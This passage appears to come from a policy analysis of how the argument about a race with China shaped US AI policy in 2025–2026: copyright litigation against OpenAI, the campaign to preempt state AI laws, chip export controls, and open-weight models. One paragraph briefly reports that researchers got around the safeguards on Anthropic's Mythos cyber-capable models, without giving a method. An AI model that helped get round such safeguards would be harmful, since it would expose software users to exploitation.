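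The US government filed in support of OpenAI in the New York Times copyright case almost eighteen months after the company asked it to weigh in on litigation. OpenAI had also asked Washington to shape international copyright policy, and the day after the filing Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick urged G20 officials to embrace fair use, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). Both steps closely match OpenAI's requests, which is some evidence of its influence.

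However, the administration had other reasons to intervene. The U.S. Department of Justice also wrote that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licences, and that the fees would subsidise "old mainstream media companies". An administration hostile to the New York Times could have reached the same position without concern about China. Most of the 20-page filing is ordinary legal argument about transformation and market harm.

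### The ROSS ruling

The clearest test of the argument in court was Thomson Reuters's lawsuit against ROSS Intelligence, a defunct start-up that had built a legal search engine. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train the search engine, using headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters publishes on Westlaw. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that the copying was not fair use. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he found thousands of headnotes substantially similar to the training material. He also weighed the harm to a potential market for AI training data, and did not think the public benefit of ROSS's product outweighed it.

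ROSS repeatedly raised the national interest on appeal. In its brief, quoted by Law360, it said the ruling "risks ending the American lead in AI development". In March 2026 it told the appeals court that fair use in training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). It later pointed the judges to the Justice Department's filing, but Thomson Reuters said the filing did not support ROSS's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

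The Third Circuit ruled against ROSS on September 29. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the appeal "no more than an ordinary copyright case", though it seemed to concern the future of legal AI. ROSS had used Westlaw's headnotes for a highly similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. It had run advertisements comparing the two, and some law firms had switched to ROSS.

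The ruling applies less clearly to chatbots, because ROSS's system only returned passages from existing judicial opinions, whereas ChatGPT writes new text for many purposes. The court stressed this difference, but lawyers expect other parties to test how far its reasoning extends, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

### The pending cases against OpenAI

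Judge Sidney Stein in New York is considering whether to decide, without a trial, the central claims in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft by the New York Times, the Authors Guild and others. By November 2026, Stein had allowed outside parties to file 56 briefs (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). News publishers, record companies and the actors' and writers' unions support the plaintiffs. OpenAI's supporters include library associations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), technology trade groups and the investment firm Khosla Ventures. Libraries depend on fair use for their own work, though they gain little from an American lead over China.

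Stein does not have to follow the Third Circuit, because New York is in a different federal circuit. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* predicts that he will get substantial guidance from a 2015 decision that let Google scan books for a search engine. The judges in that case asked whether Google's service gave readers a substitute for the books, a question unrelated to foreign competition.

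Stein could also rule against OpenAI without restricting training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, told the court that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not, according to Rijo. If Stein agreed, OpenAI might have to pay publishers or change how ChatGPT answers questions about the news, but it could keep training on the same data as its Chinese competitors.

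## The campaign to override state AI laws

Only Congress can override state AI laws across the board, as OpenAI acknowledged in its Action Plan submission in March 2025. Over the next year and a half, technology companies, the Trump administration and some members of Congress pushed for such an override, often by citing a race with foreign rivals. They had not succeeded by the end of November 2026, and a sponsor of the leading House bill was rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws.

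### The May 2025 hearing

On May 8, 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee questioned Altman, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. The chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race", according to the committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He complained that Biden's AI order had inspired state bills that could impose heavy compliance costs on start-ups. He promised a bill of his own that would "prevent needless state overregulation".

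Cruz supported the third premise by pointing to Europe. He said that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one was now more than 50 percent larger, which he credited to technology and shale. He also said that European firms received only 6 percent of the world's funding for AI start-ups, and that an EU report blamed regulation. But shale has nothing to do with digital rules, and European founders also face smaller venture capital funds and a market divided by language. Even if regulation explains much of the gap, comparing two whole economies over three decades gives little idea of what one state's safety law would cost an AI developer.

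As a precedent for blocking state laws, he cited a moratorium on internet taxes that he said Congress enacted in 1998 for ten years. The original moratorium lasted three years, and Congress later extended it. It barred only certain taxes, so states could still enforce consumer protection and other laws against internet companies.

When Senator Tim Sheehy asked each executive to name, in five words or fewer, what they needed from the government to win the race, they mostly asked for help with building things, and none mentioned state laws. Smith wanted more electricians and broader AI education, Intrator wanted it to be easier to build large things, and Su wanted policies to "help us run faster". Altman answered, "Allow supply chain. Sensible policy."

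Altman did so later in the hearing, when he said it was hard to imagine how OpenAI could comply with 50 different sets of rules and that he would prefer one light federal framework. He accepted that there would be rules and guardrails, and Tech Policy Press' *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness* quotes him asking for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". But he no longer wanted the licence he had recommended to the Senate in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* reports that he now thought requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with a changed mood. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) likewise described the senators as largely friendly and deferential.

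After the hearing, Cruz said that all four witnesses had agreed that heavy-handed, EU-style regulation would be disastrous. His question, as he recalled it in Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, covered such regulation "either at the state level, in a patchwork, or at the federal level". The witnesses' answers therefore show that they disliked heavy regulation, but not that they thought state laws in particular would give China the lead. Cruz drew that conclusion himself. A summary of the hearing by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group (2025) links to a Cruz press release whose web address includes the claim that Europe's approach "will cause China to win the AI race".

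Smith, however, told the senators that the "number one factor" in the race was whose technology the rest of the world adopted most broadly. If he was right, export policy matters more than a state's reporting rules for developers.

The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, also wanted to win the race, but she thought common technical standards would help companies move faster. She asked whether they needed NIST to set such standards. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes, while Altman said the standards could be helpful but were not necessary. The answers suggest that government involvement can sometimes speed companies up, but they don't show support for binding rules, because these standards would be voluntary.

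In *U.S. Chamber Applauds Sen. Cruz for Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*, the US Chamber of Commerce said that securing American leadership in "the global AI race" required a national policy "rather than a patchwork of state regulations".

### The ten-year moratorium

Days after the hearing, House Republicans added a moratorium to their budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision-making, except those that treated AI like any other technology. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were not yet law, so the moratorium would have made them unenforceable from the start. It would also have covered state laws on matters well beyond frontier models, such as deepfakes and automated hiring. The moratorium would not have replaced any of these laws with federal rules.

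The House passed the bill in May. In the Senate, Cruz turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money, because the rules for budget bills exclude provisions that do not affect federal finances. A state could then have kept its AI laws by giving up the money.

Opposition came from both parties. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among the opponents. The most important Republican opponent was Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She negotiated a shorter moratorium with Cruz, then withdrew her support, arguing that Congress should not block state protections for children and artists before it had passed its own. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

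That vote makes senators look more united than they were. Once the compromise had collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain by defending it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The vote is better evidence that supporters could not win a majority than that 99 senators rejected the idea.

Blackburn could object to the moratorium and still believe that China was a dangerous rival. A senator could accept the first two premises but doubt that a law against imitating a singer, or one protecting a teenager from a chatbot, would slow the development of frontier models. The moratorium's breadth made it harder to defend with the third premise, because many of the laws it covered regulated how people used AI and would not have affected the training of new models.

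The moratorium also drew objections on federalism grounds. Many Republicans believe that states should be free to govern themselves, and a ten-year ban would have stopped Republican legislatures as well as Democratic ones. The moratorium contained no federal AI rules to replace state ones, so a company could not justify it just by arguing that a model sold nationwide is a natural subject for federal law.

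China also regulates AI, which is another reason to doubt that rules alone decide the race. Since 2023 the Chinese government has required security assessments and algorithm registration for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Since September 2025 it has also required labels on AI-generated content. Cruz had offered the senators a choice between American freedom and European control without discussing how China governs AI.

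China's regulation of its own AI developers only partly answers the claim that state laws would make the US lose the race. Beijing sets the main rules for the whole country, so China's example does not show that a company can easily comply with 50 different sets of state rules. Much of Chinese regulation also serves political censorship, which few American critics of the moratorium would want to copy. But if Chinese developers can compete while meeting these requirements, anyone who claims that an American rule would lose the race needs to show that the rule is unusually burdensome.

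### The defence bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, dates the first reports of the plan to November 17. Trump endorsed it on his social network the next day, writing that China would easily catch the United States unless Congress replaced the patchwork of state laws with one federal standard. He clearly stated the third premise, but did not estimate how much time the United States was losing because of the state laws.

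Some members of Congress objected before the text of the defence bill was final. In a November 26 letter to the leaders of both chambers, they strongly opposed any "sweeping moratorium" in the bill (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, though Republicans were still looking for another. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) called this an apparent failure for a powerful coalition of technology companies backed by the White House's AI chief.

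Nine days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365. He wrote, without naming China, that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", and continued: "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." He then blamed excessive state regulation for getting in the way. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives three reasons: state laws create a patchwork that is hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; some force developers to build "ideological bias" into their models; and some regulate business beyond the state's borders.

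Only the complaint about compliance has much to do with speed. Trump's example of ideological bias was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to produce false results. That could be a good reason to oppose the law, but it doesn't depend on competition with China. Neither does the complaint about state borders, which is a constitutional one.

Trump gave the administration several ways to put pressure on states:

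- The attorney general would create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose access to some federal broadband money, the part not used for building networks.
- Other agencies would consider whether to withhold discretionary grants from states that passed or enforced laws conflicting with the order.
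- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a federal disclosure standard that overrode state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrode state laws on what models say.

The order did not repeal any state law. A state could keep its law and risk a lawsuit or a loss of funding. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group that has contested each federal preemption effort since the order, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

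Trump's wording could cover safety laws as well as Colorado's law. He told the Commerce Department to look for laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose information. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely heavily on disclosure, so whether they were at risk depended on how broadly officials read the Constitution.

Trump also ordered his advisers to draft a law for Congress, and told them it should not override state laws on child safety, state purchasing of AI, or most matters concerning data centres. The child-safety exception met one of the main objections to the moratorium, but it applied only to the proposed legislation, not to the task force or the funding conditions.

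### The March 2026 framework

The White House released the resulting recommendations, *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on March 20. The framework does not mention China. It comes closest when it warns that a patchwork of state laws would "hinder our national competitiveness" and that states should not act against a national strategy for "global AI dominance".

The White House wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, arguing that development was "inherently interstate" and affected foreign policy and national security. Newsom had taken nearly the opposite position in his veto message on SB 1047. The White House also wanted to stop states from penalising developers when other people used their models unlawfully, and from unduly burdening the use of AI for activities that would be legal without it.

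States would keep their general laws, including those against fraud and those protecting children and consumers, as well as control over zoning for data centres and their own use of AI. *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, published by Biometric Update, correctly points out that the proposal would not override every state AI law. But it would remove the parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act that govern how developers manage and report risks, and the White House proposed no equivalent federal duties. The White House wanted national security agencies to understand frontier models, partly by consulting developers, and opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules.

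The limit on developers' liability matches what Google had asked for a year earlier, and the ban on state rules for AI development matches Andreessen Horowitz's position. These requests were more specific than a general call for light regulation, so the match is some evidence of influence. However, people who favour light regulation had long supported the same distinction between making a technology and misusing it.

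### What states did in the meantime

State legislators kept passing AI laws. The trade group CCIA, which estimates on its own assumptions that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Because most of the bills had not become law and the figures combine very different kinds of bills, they are a poor measure of how much regulation a frontier developer faces. They do show that the moratorium's defeat left many legislators free to act.

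Connecticut passed a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026. CCIA opposed it at a committee hearing in March and asked Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, to veto it in May. Its letter, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), warned that the bill "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment", but Lamont signed it. CCIA had used China as an argument against federal antitrust bills in 2021, but its quoted objection in Connecticut was about inconsistent rules and did not depend on foreign competition.

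In May, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a transparency and accountability bill for the largest AI models. California and New York had already adopted similar approaches to frontier AI safety.

OpenAI responded with an approach known as "reverse federalism", supporting state laws that were compatible with one another so that a national standard could emerge from the states while Congress was still debating. Its 2025 request to Newsom about SB 53 had a similar aim.

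Reverse federalism is hard to reconcile with Lehane's 2025 claim that state laws give Chinese developers an advantage, because three identical state laws would be just as hard to enforce against a developer in Hangzhou as three different ones. Compatible laws reduce only the cost of dealing with differences between states. By supporting them, OpenAI implied that it could accept state safety rules as long as they were consistent. But it may have seen them as second best after Congress failed to act, so its support does not prove that it considered the rules harmless.

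### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have barred states from "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

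Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), it would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. Large developers would have had to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and accept outside audits, and state attorneys general could have helped enforce these duties. But the draft would have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. It would also have substituted voluntary federal standards for another California law's requirement that large AI services watermark generated images, audio and video.

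The watermarking provision is a good test of the China argument, because China already requires labels on AI-generated content. A similar duty therefore seems unlikely to make American developers lose the race. Congress might still prefer a voluntary standard for reasons unrelated to China, for example because watermarking is technically unreliable or because small differences between state rules are annoying.

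Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that White House officials had dismissed national security risks from AI for months, but that their statements and actions shifted noticeably after Anthropic in April announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cybersecurity abilities. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode too many state laws.

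Others objected to losing state laws even in return for federal ones. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which criticizes large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and sacrificed laws on child safety and civil rights. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, welcomed the effort but wanted states to keep leading, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. More than 200 state legislators asked Congress to drop preemption, as Goargula AI News (2026) reports in a summary of an Axios article.

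Haworth partly overstated her charge. The sponsors wanted to preserve laws on the use of AI after its release, along with general civil rights, privacy and product liability laws. But she was right about the ceiling on rules for development. A state that discovered a new danger in how companies trained models would have had to wait for Congress to act or for the ban to expire.

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. Its six original sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats. The duties in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text as introduced, increase with a company's size:

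| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; register with the government; undergo an annual audit |
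| Very large frontier | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety measures continuously |

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with the possibility of renewal. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives a state this power. The bill would have spared companies from differing state rules, but it could have slowed a frontier developer more than the laws it would have replaced.

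In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that this clause targeted laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States would have kept their general laws, their rules on the use of AI, and their protections for minors. The subjects closed to states did not include whistleblower protections, which SB 53 also contains.

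Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI safeguards, found two problems with the bill's timing. The bill would have preempted state rules immediately, although the market for licensed assessors would take years to develop, and it had dropped the draft's three-year limit on preemption. Delaying preemption until the assessors were ready would easily solve the first problem. Resolving the second means choosing between giving companies permanent certainty and making Congress revisit the issue.

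Obernolte said the bill would ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He did not name China in that statement. A release from Trahan's office, reproduced by Capitol Releases, described "a race against the clock" to pass the bill before the next major incident.

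On November 19, Trahan published a summary of an updated version that switched to floor preemption. Under this approach, a state could require an incident report within 24 hours even if the federal deadline were 72. She said in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service that the full text would follow, but she had not released it by November 29.

The change would remove much of what companies wanted from the bill, because they would have to meet both the new federal duties and any stricter state rules. A federal floor could still make state laws more alike, since legislators satisfied with it would have less reason to write their own. But it could not guarantee the single national standard that the Chamber of Commerce and CCIA had asked for.

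### How much the China argument accomplished

The executive order is the strongest evidence that the argument affected policy. Trump gave the race as the reason for acting against state laws in the order, as he had three weeks earlier in a post that named China. This is much more direct than the general references to leadership in most federal AI documents. OpenAI had linked state AI laws to Chinese competition in March 2025, so the reasoning was circulating in Washington well before Trump used it.

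It is harder to show that the China argument changed Trump's mind. He had promised lighter rules before the companies sent in their requests, and the order also reflects his dislike of laws like Colorado's. Businesses with no Chinese competitor in AI also wanted a single national standard. An administration with these views and allies might have issued a similar order without the China argument, perhaps with a different justification in its opening paragraph.

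In Congress, the China argument met resistance because voters worried about children, state officials had their own interests, and federal protections were lacking. Most legislators could vote against the moratorium without disputing that China was a rival. The later House bills attracted Democratic sponsors by adding safety duties, and their sponsors emphasised American leadership and the danger of incidents more than freeing companies from rules. This suggests that the China argument could help put preemption on the agenda but could not win enough votes without concessions that made preemption less deregulatory.

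The FRONTIER Act has little time left, since it will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action after the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Democrats will hold the majority in the next House, so companies that want Congress to override state laws will need their support. The Democrats' lead sponsor on the issue has already moved to a federal floor.

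## Chip exports and open models

The largest AI developers mostly agreed that the federal government should override state AI laws, but the industry is divided over selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia has argued that China will have AI anyway, so American companies may as well supply the chips. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers stay close to the frontier only with American help, so the United States should withhold it. Meta has cited competition with China to defend open-weight models, which developers in China can also use.

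### Nvidia's case for selling to China

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, told investors in May 2025 that China already had AI and that the question was whether one of the world's largest AI markets would run on American technology. He was using the first premise of the China argument against a trade restriction instead of a safety rule.

The rest of the case is that Chinese developers who cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Those companies' products are worse but good enough for much of the work, and the sales pay for better ones. Engineers also start writing software for Chinese chips instead of for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and become harder to win back. Eventually China has a chip industry that does not need the United States and competes with it abroad. If Nvidia keeps selling, the argument goes, Huawei has fewer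 customers, Nvidia has more money for research, and Washington keeps a supply it can threaten to cut off. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Huang telling a podcaster in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

This is a serious argument, particularly if the rivalry lasts for decades. It is less clear how much of the Chinese market Nvidia has lost because of the controls. Technopolis News reports that critics trace as much as 20 percent of the company's revenue to demand linked to China. It also reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, despite the export ban. Some of that training may have happened in data centres outside China. If so, some Chinese developers responded to the controls by renting Nvidia's chips abroad rather than turning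 to Huawei.

### Anthropic's case for tighter controls

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies have closed the gaps in their export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese AI has spread through much of the world.

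Anthropic considers chips the main difference between these futures. It accepts that Chinese developers have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but thinks they lack computing power and the money to buy it. It cites an estimate that the chips Huawei produces will have 4 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese manufacturers do not have the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they cannot yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

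A common objection is that a shortage of chips will force Chinese researchers to invent more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that finding such methods takes many experiments, which need computing power. A developer with more chips can therefore also improve its algorithms faster, and this advantage grows as AI does more of the research.

Anthropic replies to Nvidia that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the export controls. The Made in China 2025 programme and a national semiconductor fund started years earlier. Anthropic also cites Chinese executives who say the shortage of chips is a main constraint. One, at a large cloud company, called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. These executives are well placed to know what is holding them back, but anyone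 who hopes to import chips has a reason to reassure Beijing that imports won't slow that progress.

The small gap between US and Chinese models is the hardest fact for Anthropic to explain. If Huawei's output is so far below Nvidia's, Chinese models should be much further behind than "several months", Anthropic's minimum estimate. Anthropic attributes the small gap to distillation and to chips that Chinese developers obtain or use despite the controls. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their main models in Southeast Asian data centres, which the controls allowed because they covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet.

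This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because a narrow gap can always be blamed on leaks in the controls. A fairer test would be to close the leaks and see whether the American lead grows towards the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic predicts. The 4 percent estimate is also rough, since it leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

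Anthropic asked policymakers to stop chip smuggling and restrict Chinese access to foreign data centres, to punish distillation and make clear that it is illegal, and to promote American AI abroad. Nvidia also wants the world to use American technology, but Anthropic would exclude China.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei supports both tighter chip controls and strict domestic rules. He wants independent testers to examine the most capable models for four kinds of danger, including help with biological weapons, and he wants the government to be able to block a model that fails. This nearly reverses the argument that the race with China is a reason not to regulate. Anthropic warned in May that a close race could make governments reluctant to regulate AI "for fear of falling behind", and it argues that a larger lead would make regulation easier.

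### What the US government decided

Washington has moved back and forth between the two positions.

| Date | Decision | Whose position it was closer to |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the diffusion rule, which limits chip sales to most countries | Anthropic |
| April 2025 | The Commerce Department requires a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Anthropic |
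| May 2025 | The department says it will rescind the diffusion rule and stops enforcing it | Nvidia |
| July–August 2025 | The Trump administration agrees to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Nvidia |
| January 2026 | The department begins to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case | Nvidia |
| November 2026 | New rules keep advanced American chips out of foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely | Anthropic |

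When the Commerce Department announced the end of the diffusion rule, it argued that the rule would stifle American innovation, burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The complaint about innovation is close to the third premise, but the one about allies would apply even if China were not a competitor. In June 2026, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the rule as under a policy of non-enforcement.

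Anthropic had asked for limits on the H20 a month before the government imposed them. But officials had reportedly discussed such limits in January, so the timing is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the decision. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion on chips it could no longer sell.

The reversal in July is better evidence of Nvidia's influence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who was in charge of the controls, defended it by saying that the United States should sell China enough chips to keep its developers dependent on American technology, while holding back the best ones. Huang had made the same argument. But Lutnick also linked the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed, so the administration might have made the concession without accepting Huang's claims about Huawei.

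Trump announced in December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, that he would allow sales of the H200 to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says that the January change in licensing followed months of lobbying by Huang. The Commerce Department required that an outside laboratory test the chips, that buyers not use them for military purposes, and that China receive no more than half as many as American customers bought. The government would also collect a 25 percent tariff when the chips passed through the United States from Taiwan, where they are made. Trump emphasised jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers in his announcement, so money was at least part of the reason.

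Officials then approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export licensing, pressed staff to work faster. He sometimes did so over other agencies' objections, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026).

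But the Chinese government did not want most of the chips. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described July deliveries as negligible. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first chips arrived in August under China's own import licences, which forced companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

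On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace".

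Beijing's refusal weakens Nvidia's argument. Huang had predicted that legal sales would keep China on American chips, but when the sales became legal, the Chinese government restricted them to protect its own industry. Nvidia could reply that Beijing had learned from three years of controls not to rely on American suppliers. That may be partly true, but China's earlier chip programmes suggest that it would have wanted independence anyway.

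The refusal also raises a question for Anthropic, because a government that desperately needed computing power would not normally leave 600,000 powerful chips in a warehouse. The Chinese government may be willing to accept slower AI progress to help its chipmakers, or it may know that its companies can rent better chips abroad.

The November 16 rules target such rentals. Foreign data centres will have to either certify that they serve no Chinese customers or do without advanced American chips. The investment bank Jefferies expects this to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. Anthropic had asked for restrictions on foreign data centres six months earlier, and its request was specific enough to be some evidence of influence. But members of Congress had already proposed something similar, a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

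### Controls on Anthropic's own models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to require a licence before any foreign person, even an Anthropic employee in the United States, could access the company's Mythos and Fable models. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on the company's models, which could find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched Mythos and Fable off for everyone.

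Mayer Brown called the order unprecedented because the department had long told companies that using software over the internet was not an export. Two weeks later, the department exempted some trusted partners from the limits on Mythos 5. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after a security review, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

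An American rule kept an American frontier model from most of its customers for up to eighteen days, which is the kind of harm the third premise describes. The rule was an emergency order, not a domestic safety law, and was meant partly to keep dangerous capabilities from Chinese and Russian military intelligence. In 2025, Anthropic had itself recommended export restrictions on some model weights, but this order went much further by covering ordinary use of a model.

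### What follows if chip controls work

If chip controls can slow China, the first premise is not strictly true, but Chinese developers may still not slow down just because American developers do. Someone can consistently believe both, because a safety test in California does not reduce the supply of chips to a company in Hangzhou.

Effective chip controls would also make a safety rule less risky. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and a rule would delay their releases by two months. The rule alone would use up a third of their lead. If better chip controls extended the lead to twelve months, the United States could adopt both policies and still be ten months ahead.

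If the controls cannot slow China, the case for them is weaker, because American companies lose sales for little benefit. The controls might still raise the cost of Chinese AI or keep some chips from the Chinese military. But selling Nvidia's chips to China helps a rival if they make a large difference to Chinese AI, and if they make little difference, it is harder to see why China would remain dependent on them. Nvidia's best answer is that Chinese chips are close substitutes, so China would lose little by switching while Nvidia would lose its Chinese customers for good. Anthropic's figures on Huawei suggest that Chinese chips were not yet close substitutes in 2026, at least in the quantities China needed.

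The disagreement also depends on timing. Anthropic expects AI to transform the economy and the military by 2028, probably before China could make enough advanced chips of its own. If so, it matters much less whether the controls help Huawei in the 2030s. If the most important developments come later, Huang's concern about creating a stronger competitor deserves more weight.

### Meta's case for open models

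Mark Zuckerberg set out Meta's position in a July 2024 essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He answered the objection that open models help China by arguing that China would get American models even if they were closed, because it is good at espionage and a model's weights fit on a thumb drive. He added that closed models would leave a few large companies and America's adversaries with the best AI, while start-ups and universities went without it.

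The risk of theft is real, but it does not follow that companies should give the weights away. Companies could instead protect the weights better, and Altman asked the government to help with this in his op-ed two days later. Publishing the weights also gives them to everyone at once, whereas a thief has to succeed first and may not share them.

The drawback became public that November. According to CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with links to the military, had used a Llama model for military purposes. Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded by calling for a bill that could have effectively prohibited open-weight releases. PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models* reports that Meta said the use was unauthorised and the model outdated. Meta's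 terms already banned military use, so the case shows that such terms can do little once the weights are public.

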